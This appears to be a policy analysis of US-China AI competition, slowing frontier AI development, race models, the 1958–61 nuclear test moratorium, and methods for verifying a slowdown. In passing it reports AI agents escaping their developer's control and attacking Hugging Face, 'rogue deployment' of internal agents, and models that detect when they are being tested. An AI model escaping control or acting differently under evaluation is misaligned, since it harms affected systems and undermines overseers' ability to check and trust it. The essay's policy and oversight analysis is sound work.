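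Some much-quoted figures make the gap look smaller still. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that it had "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure compares ratings on a leaderboard called Arena, where the best American model had 1,503 in March 2026 and the best Chinese model had 1,464. Arena's ratings come from people who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means very little. By the usual formula, a gap of 39 points means people prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, gave a similar figure of about 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

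The gap was much wider in cyberattacks, a more dangerous ability. When the British and American governments tested K3 in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot's own benchmarks had suggested a smaller gap. Of 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on 19 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Neither set of results settles how far behind K3 was overall, because companies choose which benchmarks to publish and the government test covered only one skill.

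| Measure | American lead |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch's index, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch's index, closed over open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months |
| Arena ratings, March 2026 | 39 points, or a 56 per cent preference |
| Government test of cyberattack skill, July 2026 | 76.2 per cent against 32.2 |

Four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability. This estimate mostly compares released models, and the American companies have stronger ones they have not released. A lead measured in months also does not reflect changes in the pace of progress. If the leader doubles its pace and the follower stays seven months behind, the capability gap between them doubles.

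### Chips, open weights and distillation

The American lead rests largely on compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the best that Chinese companies may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In November 2026 it also moved to stop Chinese companies from getting round the rules by renting computing power in data centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, but the small number of orders is a sign that the controls, while slowing China now, also give it a stronger reason to make its own chips.

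Export controls help most if the slowdown is short. Chinese chips probably wouldn't catch up during a slowdown of one or two years, but they might during the slowdown of "many years" that the AI Futures Project wants.

Open-weight models erode the lead, and no later agreement can undo that. Moonshot posted K3's weights within two weeks of announcing the model. Any developer can now start from K3, including one in a country that has joined no agreement, and could still do so if Moonshot stopped work tomorrow.

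Distillation lets a rival copy some of the abilities that another developer paid to discover, without having that developer's model weights. The rival sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This does not give the rival more chips, and a model trained only on another model's answers will usually approach that model's abilities rather than exceed them.

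In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil models such as Claude and GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said distillation is common among AI companies, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but the American complaint is about whose models the Chinese companies copied and how they got access.

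### Who keeps moving in each case

The earlier example can show how much these leads matter. In that example, the leading company is 24 months from the dangerous level of capability, and a slowdown halves the speed of capability progress while safety work keeps 80 per cent of its speed. Suppose also that the next American company is three months behind the leader and China is seven months behind. For now, assume that no developer's pace depends on another's.

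| Who slows | Who keeps moving | First arrival at the dangerous level | Safety work by then at the developers that slowed, in months at the old speed | The lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Everyone | 24 months | 24 | Unchanged |
| One American company | Other American companies and China | 27 months | 21.6 | Gone after 6 months |
| All companies in allied democracies | China | 31 months | 24.8 | Gone after 14 months |
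| The United States and China | Developers much further behind | 48 months | 38.4 | Kept |

When one company slows, it gives up its whole lead, and the world gains at most three months. A company that chose not to slow then reaches the dangerous level first. By that point, the company that slowed has done less safety work than if it had kept going.

Amodei has an argument for going first that isn't in the table. He believes that good practices spread because job candidates and customers favour the companies that adopt them, and that this works better when the company setting the example is ahead. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practices led them to choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, Amodei writes, other companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. OpenAI committed to embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did,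 which is some evidence for his view. But accepting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead, so their spread doesn't show that rivals would copy a real slowdown.

When all the companies in allied democracies slow, they gain less than a month of safety work. They would gain much more from the same lead by continuing at full speed until just short of the dangerous level and then stopping for seven months. By the time China caught up, they would have done 29.6 months' worth of safety work, because nothing would have slowed that work during the first two years. However, they would have to know where the dangerous level was, and stopping so close to it carries risks.

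This case also requires every major company to take part. Leicht and Singer warn that if even one major developer defects, nearly all the risk remains. In the example, if one American company three months behind carried on, the whole group's gain would fall from seven months to three. Zuckerberg had already said each laboratory could set its own pace, so this was a practical problem in 2026. A voluntary agreement would probably not have been enough.

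A mutual slowdown adds 14.4 months of safety work and leaves the gap in AI progress between the two countries unchanged. But the American lead doubles in calendar time, from seven months to 14, because both countries take twice as long to make the same progress. The longer lead appeals to Americans and partly explains China's reluctance.

### Whether a follower slows when the leader does

The table treats China's pace as fixed, but a country that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows. Suppose that half of China's present pace comes from American work, and that this half shrinks in proportion when American companies slow. If those companies halve their speed, China falls to 75 per cent of its present speed, and the seven-month gap takes 28 months to close instead of 14. After that, China would have nothing left to copy and would progress at half its present speed, no faster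 than the United States. The democracies would therefore gain as much time by slowing alone as they would from a mutual slowdown.

If only a quarter of China's pace came from copying, it would catch up after about 19 months and reach the dangerous level after about 38. By then, safety work would total about 30.6 months, roughly midway between the table's results for slowing alone and slowing together.

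The case for slowing without China depends heavily on how fast China could go by itself, which nobody has measured. If distillation turned out to be the main reason the gap has narrowed, that would be a good argument for slowing.

The effect may be weaker than in these examples. A follower would not slow at once, because it still has months of the leader's published methods and released models to work through. It could also move researchers from copying to original work. Chinese developers can copy only what they have access to, which is mostly what American companies release, so a company that kept releasing models while it slowed its internal research would, for a while, give them as much to copy as before.

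Withholding new models keeps them from developers who would copy them, but also from the universities and nonprofits that study them for safety. Giving vetted outside safety researchers access would reduce this conflict but not remove it, because a company would still have to decide whom to trust.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how a race affects the care that developers take. Their model makes these assumptions:

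1. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the first to finish wins everything.
2. Each team has some level of capability, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
3. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.
4. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe success at 1 − e. The number e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

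Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team cuts its safety just far enough to win, to s − Δ, that is the chance that its own AI is safe. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e) × s. It therefore leaves the leader alone as long as

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

and the leader, knowing this, chooses the highest level of safety that satisfies the condition. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less the leader can be as careful as possible.

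A large lead is useful because it gives the leader time to work on safety. This supports the case for preserving the American lead, provided that the companies do use the time that way. But less enmity between rivals has the same effect as a larger lead, and a policy can easily increase both the lead and the enmity. If export controls raised the lead from 0.3 to 0.36 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4.

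The race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams and, surprisingly, when the teams have more information. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is a half. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions when its rival is close behind. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises to two thirds.

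That result does not justify keeping AI companies ignorant about each other. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to race. Two governments that wanted a slowdown would each need some of the same information to check whether the other was complying.

The model also leaves out time. Each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can learn during a delay, or slow down now and speed up later. The model also assumes that every team knows the risk. Trump considers the warnings exaggerated, and a government that sees little danger will cut safety further than the formula predicts.

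### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union once stopped a dangerous technological competition at the same time, without a treaty or inspectors. In the 1950s they were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the public was increasingly alarmed by radioactive fallout. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. It had just completed a large series of tests. The Americans and British had not, so they carried on. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were to begin in Geneva. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in the meantime, set off two more bombs in early November. After that all three countries stopped for almost 34 months.

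France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The countries that had promised kept their weapons laboratories open. At Los Alamos, American scientists carried out small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, and both sides kept designing weapons they could not test.

On 10 July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told a meeting of scientists that nuclear testing would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he passed Khrushchev a note objecting, and that Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. The Soviet government announced its decision at the end of August and tested a bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months. The test on 30 October, at about 50 megatons, was the largest human-made explosion ever.

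The first test came only seven weeks after Khrushchev's announcement to the scientists. That is very little time to prepare 50 tests, and President Kennedy said in March 1962 that secret preparations had been under way for many months. The laboratories had also had almost three years to build up an overhang of designs, and the Soviet Union chose when to start testing them.

The United States had kept some things ready, and it tested a device underground in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet test. But it needed nearly eight months, until 25 April 1962, to begin a series in the atmosphere. Kennedy said that a free society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never take place, or hold large laboratories on standby until another country broke an agreement. He was justifying new atmospheric tests to the public, so he had a motive to make staying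 ready sound hopeless. In 1963 the three countries banned all tests except those underground, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that America maintained its laboratories and stayed ready to test in the atmosphere again. His government thus committed itself to something like what he had said a free society could not do, although continued underground testing gave the scientists real work.

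The delay as a whole did not clearly favour the Soviet Union. By the end of 1958 the United States had carried out more than twice as many tests, and the Soviet Union could not narrow that gap while the moratorium lasted. Kennedy said that the 1961 tests had not given the Soviet Union superiority. It did gain a head start of some months in atmospheric testing, because it had prepared better than the United States for the end of the moratorium.

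A country that paused AI development would face the same problem. It would want to keep its researchers, data and compute ready in case a rival resumed, but to the rival those preparations would look like a plan to resume first. A resumption would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Everyone knew within days that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in the atmosphere, but a training run produces no comparable signal, so a country could resume months before anyone outside noticed.

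### How to deal with China

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower AI but also demanded that America stay ahead. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", and he wanted continued restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. In November he repeated that the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In his view, the lead gives democracies room to slow down. The numbers above support this, but the lead is only seven months, so democracies could delay by at most that long without losing it.

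Beijing rejected the September call within two days. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Some Chinese officials take the risks seriously, and ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage them. But China could reasonably object to slowing down while still being unable to buy the best chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's question as "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

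Leicht and Singer doubt that the refusal is permanent. They attribute it to geopolitics and think China's position may change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, a follower could become willing to slow down when its models reach the level that frightened the leader's developers. Given the length of the American lead, that would be a few months after the leader slows down.

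The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland would also look for ways to slow China down. The history of nuclear testing in 1958 lends some support to pausing first, because a Soviet halt that looked like propaganda preceded a mutual one. But the Americans took seven months to join and used that time to finish their own tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing before both sides stopped. If China took seven months to respond to an American pause and kept its present speed, it would have caught up by the time it agreed.

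The project can reply that losing the lead is worth accepting if racing would probably end in disaster for both countries. That holds for anyone who shares the project's estimate of the danger. Someone like Amodei, who thinks careful companies can make the danger very small, has much less reason to risk the lead on how China responds.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Simon Goldstein, 2026) assumes that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten "throttling" and use the threat to obtain a slowdown that binds both countries. Chips and rented computing power are the obvious things to throttle. Salib and Goldstein would bargain with these restrictions, whereas Amodei wants to keep the export controls whatever China does on safety.

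Salib and Goldstein have identified the weak point in Amodei's plan, which is that China has little reason to slow down in return for nothing. But a threat of this kind works only if China believes that the United States would lift the pressure after a deal, and it can invite retaliation. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals that much modern technology depends on, and the two countries were still negotiating over supplies more than a year later, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In the race model, such a contest could increase the enmity faster than it increases the lead.

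### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments began talking about AI less than two weeks after Beijing's rejection. Economic officials met in New York to discuss sharing information about AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two countries agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They could not agree on what to call the subject, so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements.

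An incident hotline could prevent one kind of disaster, though it does not slow anything down. If AI agents escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack by the American government. With a trusted hotline, Washington could explain quickly. Amodei applauded the step.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without describing them. Bessent gave more detail, saying both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military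 decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He added that this had nothing to do with competition over the technology, and that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, noted that the dispute over chips remained unresolved. The United States had tightened its controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

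By then, the two governments had agreed to nothing that limited how fast either country could develop AI. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that they next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared requirements would delay releases in both countries without requiring either to accept second place. They would slow the race only if they also applied to models that companies use internally and never release.

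## Checking the other side's pace

In the earlier example, a slowdown by both the United States and China gained 14.4 months of safety work, provided that both countries kept to it. Neither government would take the other's word for that, so each would need verification, which means using evidence to check that another party is keeping to an agreed limit. Verification can't give either government certainty, so each has to decide how much doubt it can accept.

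### How sure a government has to be

Suppose that a mutual slowdown is worth 14 units to a country, that slowing down while the other side cheats costs it 20, and that not slowing down is worth nothing either way. If p is the chance that the other side complies, slowing down pays when

p × 14 > (1 − p) × 20

which is true when p is greater than 20 ÷ 34, or about 59 per cent. If the country would discover cheating early enough to respond, its loss might be only 5. Then p has to exceed only 5 ÷ 19, or about 26 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, and a government that dreaded falling behind would put the loss higher than 20.

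Inspectors who sometimes fail are still useful, as the same numbers show.

| Chance of catching a cheat early | Expected loss if the other side cheats | Chance of compliance needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 | 59% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 47% |
| 80% | 8 | 36% |
| 100% | 5 | 26% |

A government that thinks its rival is as likely to cheat as to comply should reject a deal without verification, but accept one that gives it an even chance of catching a cheat early. False accusations make a deal less attractive. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats but also wrongly accuse a quarter of honest rivals, and every accusation ends the deal, the expected gain from an honest rival falls to 10.5 units. The rival must then be at least 43 per cent likely to comply for the deal to be worth accepting, up from 36 per cent.

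How quickly a country needs to detect cheating depends on the size of the lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and halves its speed, while China secretly continues at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so if the United States finds out after four months, it has lost two months of its lead, and if it finds out after 14 months, it has lost all of it. If American companies then needed three months to get back to full speed, they would lose another month and a half. If the United States cheated instead, China would be nine months behind after four months, rather than seven.

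Verification can also make cheating less likely. Suppose a cheat gains 10 units if nobody notices and loses 15 if someone does. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above 40 per cent. Wagman (2026) argues for this approach in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*. A former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, she considers perfect verification impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice. Under her proposal, the two countries would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which kinds of development to slow or pause when the signs appeared, rather than negotiate a speed for AI.

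### What inspectors could look at

Britain's Air Staff overestimated German aircraft production by 16 per cent in August 1939, even though aircraft are easy to define. AI progress has no agreed unit, so inspectors would have to watch several things that contribute to it.

They would also need a promise precise enough to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026 by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum, discusses how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. "No new model will help with research for 14 days" is such a claim, unlike "We will take adequate time for safety." The paper describes three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Oversight could mean inspectors inside a company, proof could be technical evidence that a computation was what its owner claims, and infrastructure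 checks would concern chips and data centres. The authors think the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries could settle on any of them.

| What to check | How to check it | How ready the method is | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Production and sales records, electricity use, intelligence, inspections | Mostly familiar methods, but finding all existing chips would be a large job | Small or secret sites |
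| Large training runs | Inspectors at data centres, monitoring of what chips are doing | Physical inspection is possible now, while automatic monitoring needs development | Runs at secret sites, and progress that needs no large run |
| Research compute | Logs of every job a company runs, with audits | Designed in detail but not proven | Capability research under another label |
| Internal use of models | Embedded evaluators, automatic screening of what models are asked to do | In early use at some companies | Models running on unmonitored chips |
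| Algorithmic progress | Interviews, whistleblowers, review of code, tests of finished models | Interviews and whistleblowing are ready, automated review is not | Ideas that researchers test on a few chips |

Chips are the easiest of these to track, because only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have governments follow new chips from the factory and search for those already sold. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each country would assume that the other was hiding some chips. They point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If inspectors found 99 per cent of ten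 million chips, 100,000 would still be missing.

The draft sets its limits in operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs during training:

- It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

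The limits on chips and on training are consistent with each other. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Inspectors at a monitored site have to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The draft's long-term solution is a tamper-resistant mechanism on the chip. Until one exists, inspectors would need continuing physical access, which is feasible but intrusive.

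These terms go well beyond pacing, since the draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. Developers used more than 10²⁴ operations for some models already public in 2025, and the institute estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that number. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments could use the same mechanisms for a slowdown, with higher limits.

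The draft also leaves the world's chips in existence, so a country that walked out could resume quickly. It acknowledges this problem and considers decommissioning chips and the factories that supply them, which might force a country that quit to spend a decade rebuilding. It opts for the milder version so that people can keep using today's AI. That version relies on good verification and a willingness to enforce the deal, because detecting a violation early is worth much less if nobody has decided how to respond.

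### Research compute and internal use

Counting chips and stopping large training runs would not slow a company that used its existing chips to find better methods. Checking a cap on research compute requires knowing what each job was for. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log each job's chip-hours and details such as who ran it and on which model, then publish the totals by category. They think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to find loopholes. With extra auditing, they believe they could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Even if that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20 per cent for capability research would be using at most 26 per cent, far below the 66 per cent in their example without a cap.

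How work is labeled is harder to audit than the number of hours. Westover and Sheffield note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capability research. That rule would be hard to misapply, but it would leave companies no room under the cap for extra safety work. Their own definition exempts some safety research and product development, though they would drop those exemptions if inspectors found them too hard to judge.

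Waiting periods and freezes need another kind of check, because inspectors have to know which models a company uses to do its research. Scher (2026), who is also the draft treaty's first-named author, catalogues 28 methods in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* and suggests automatic classifiers that would read everything the models are asked to do and flag forbidden research. Companies already use such classifiers to detect other misuse, so extending them to AI research would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to an outsider that the classifiers covered every chip.

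A pilot in early 2026 gives some idea of what companies will tolerate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they were using internally for one month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concerns the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate outside their developer's control, and doesn't measure the pace of research. But four fierce competitors opened their internal AI use to the same outsider, and METR reported that, with a few noted exceptions, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

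### Why better algorithms are the hardest thing to see

A developer that finds a more efficient way to train can build a better model with the same chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A treaty that banned only larger runs would have allowed most of them. Outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train these models, so a foreign government that relied on their estimates would have misjudged how Anthropic was making progress.

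Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so limits on it would slow algorithmic progress too. But such limits become less effective over time. According to the draft treaty, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has been falling by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval, and inspectors would have to lower the limits until they were monitoring ordinary computers. A single idea can also produce about two years' progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

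The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. The research limits are the hardest part to verify, because early experiments can be small. In a study that Scher cites, Peter Barnett found that developers could have developed about half of the innovations in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

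A cheat would still have trouble testing and using new methods. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so testing them properly takes more compute, which is easier to detect. Inspectors could also review the code for training runs at monitored sites, where most of the world's compute would be. An unpublished, undeclared method in that code would be a sign of secret research, so the cheat could not safely use its discoveries there.

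Researchers could also reveal a secret AI project. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of them are relevant to frontier AI, few enough to interview. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks a similar programme and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. Scher acknowledges that some of the other methods in the catalogue, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, could be used for political repression.

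AI that automates research would remove much of this protection. A secret project now needs skilled people as well as chips. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips, and there may be no one to defect or confess. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. A government that waits for stronger evidence of danger before negotiating may lose its best method of verification while it waits.

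### Measuring results instead

Inspectors could measure the models themselves instead of looking for the ideas behind them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Companies would commit not to go below a certain loss until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Better algorithms and more compute both reduce the loss, so this measure would catch progress that a count of operations misses.

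OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the company's measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Outsiders could not have detected this roughly sevenfold acceleration by counting OpenAI's chips.

But a model can improve a lot without any change in its pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later model o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has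 its own alignment problems. It also warns that companies could use the wait to find better training methods.

The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on loss would be good but weaker than its other proposals. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that companies could game it, though less easily than a safety case. Pachocki himself lists the difficulty of comparing laboratories as a drawback. OpenAI measured its loss on its own code, so a Chinese company could not reproduce the figure. Two rival countries would need a common test that neither could see in advance and train for.

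Capability tests would capture the effects of reinforcement learning. If a country had promised to halt progress and its models' scores jumped without explanation, that would justify an investigation. It would not prove cheating, because researchers cannot yet predict well how capable a model will be from what went into it. Some models also detect when they are being tested, and inspectors can't test a model they don't know exists.

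### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the closest thing to a working inspection system. In September, Amodei described them as the key to verifying any commitment on pacing. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

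In October the company began giving this access to METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

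In May METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used models, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. In November, after seeing extensive internal data, METR thought it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was trying to deceive anyone, and the evidence was open to several interpretations. But Anthropic publicly wanted to slow down, and outsiders with access still had doubts about its account of its own risks. A rival government would have even less reason to accept such a report without checking.

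In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues that the arrangement is worthless because METR has too few staff, is not independent, and has no power that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

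METR's critical reviews are good evidence against the suspicion that it would approve whatever Anthropic did, but they don't resolve the problem that a company able to end an inspection at will is most likely to do so when the inspectors find something serious. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and plant owners can't remove them. Amodei's outline for legislation would also require embedded evaluators, which would remove this weakness if the law gave the evaluators a right of access.

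Even then, the evaluators would solve only part of the problem. As Wagman points out, they work inside a company, while the United States and China need assurance about each other. Beijing has no reason to trust a Californian nonprofit's word that American companies have slowed down. It might trust Chinese inspectors, or a joint body, using methods that METR and others had already tried.

### What the White House accord adds

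The accord of 29 September 2026 extends outside scrutiny to more companies, including Google, Meta and xAI. Its four layers of oversight include external audits, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Trump issued an executive order the same day. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

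Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This summary is fair on pacing. The terms set no speed limit, so an auditor could find every control in order at a company that was doubling its pace.

It may still prove useful later, because the companies will have outside auditors who know their systems before anyone agrees on a limit. A government that wanted to impose a compute cap quickly would be better off with those auditors already in place.

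### Whether inspection gives away too much

The most serious objection to inspection is that it exposes secrets. Ideas about algorithms are often small enough for an inspector to remember without copying a file. The United States has more to lose from leaks because its companies are ahead. The draft treaty's authors list leaks among its drawbacks, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment for the same reason.

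One reply is to control who sees what. Anthropic shows its evaluators information that it would not publish, and they publish their conclusions. The contract with METR lets Anthropic remove confidential details, but METR may disclose that the company did so and whether any finding depended significantly on what is missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. This is a reasonable arrangement between a company and a nonprofit. Two governments would find it harder to agree on one, since the conclusions persuade only people who trust the inspectors.

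Another reply, which Scher suggests, is that an AI could review a company's code and report only whether it had found a violation. Neither government could rely on the AI until it was sure that nobody had tampered with the AI and that the company had shown it all the code. Inspectors could also limit themselves to evidence that reveals little, such as the number of chips at a site and how much power they draw. But the evidence that reveals least about a company's algorithms is also the least useful for judging how fast they are improving.

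Some disclosure may be worthwhile even when it informs competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the loss figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He thinks the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs that.

The earlier sum can include this cost. Suppose inspection leaks secrets worth c units whether or not the other side complies. The gain from a mutual slowdown falls to 14 − c, the loss from early-detected cheating rises to 5 + c, and the chance of compliance needed becomes

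(5 + c) ÷ 19

If c is 3, that is 42 per cent, still well below the 59 per cent needed without verification. Inspection is worthwhile unless the leaks do more than about 6 units of harm. A country with valuable secrets and a large lead might well put the harm that high, and would then prefer less revealing checks.

The nuclear powers faced the same choice in 1963. They could detect tests in the atmosphere from a distance, but the United States wanted inspections on Soviet soil to be sure about underground ones, and the two sides could not agree on how many. So they banned the tests they could check and allowed underground testing, which continued for decades. A first agreement on AI might similarly cover data centres and large training runs but not algorithms. AI companies would then put more effort into algorithms. The agreement would still gain some time, but less each year as the algorithms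 improved.
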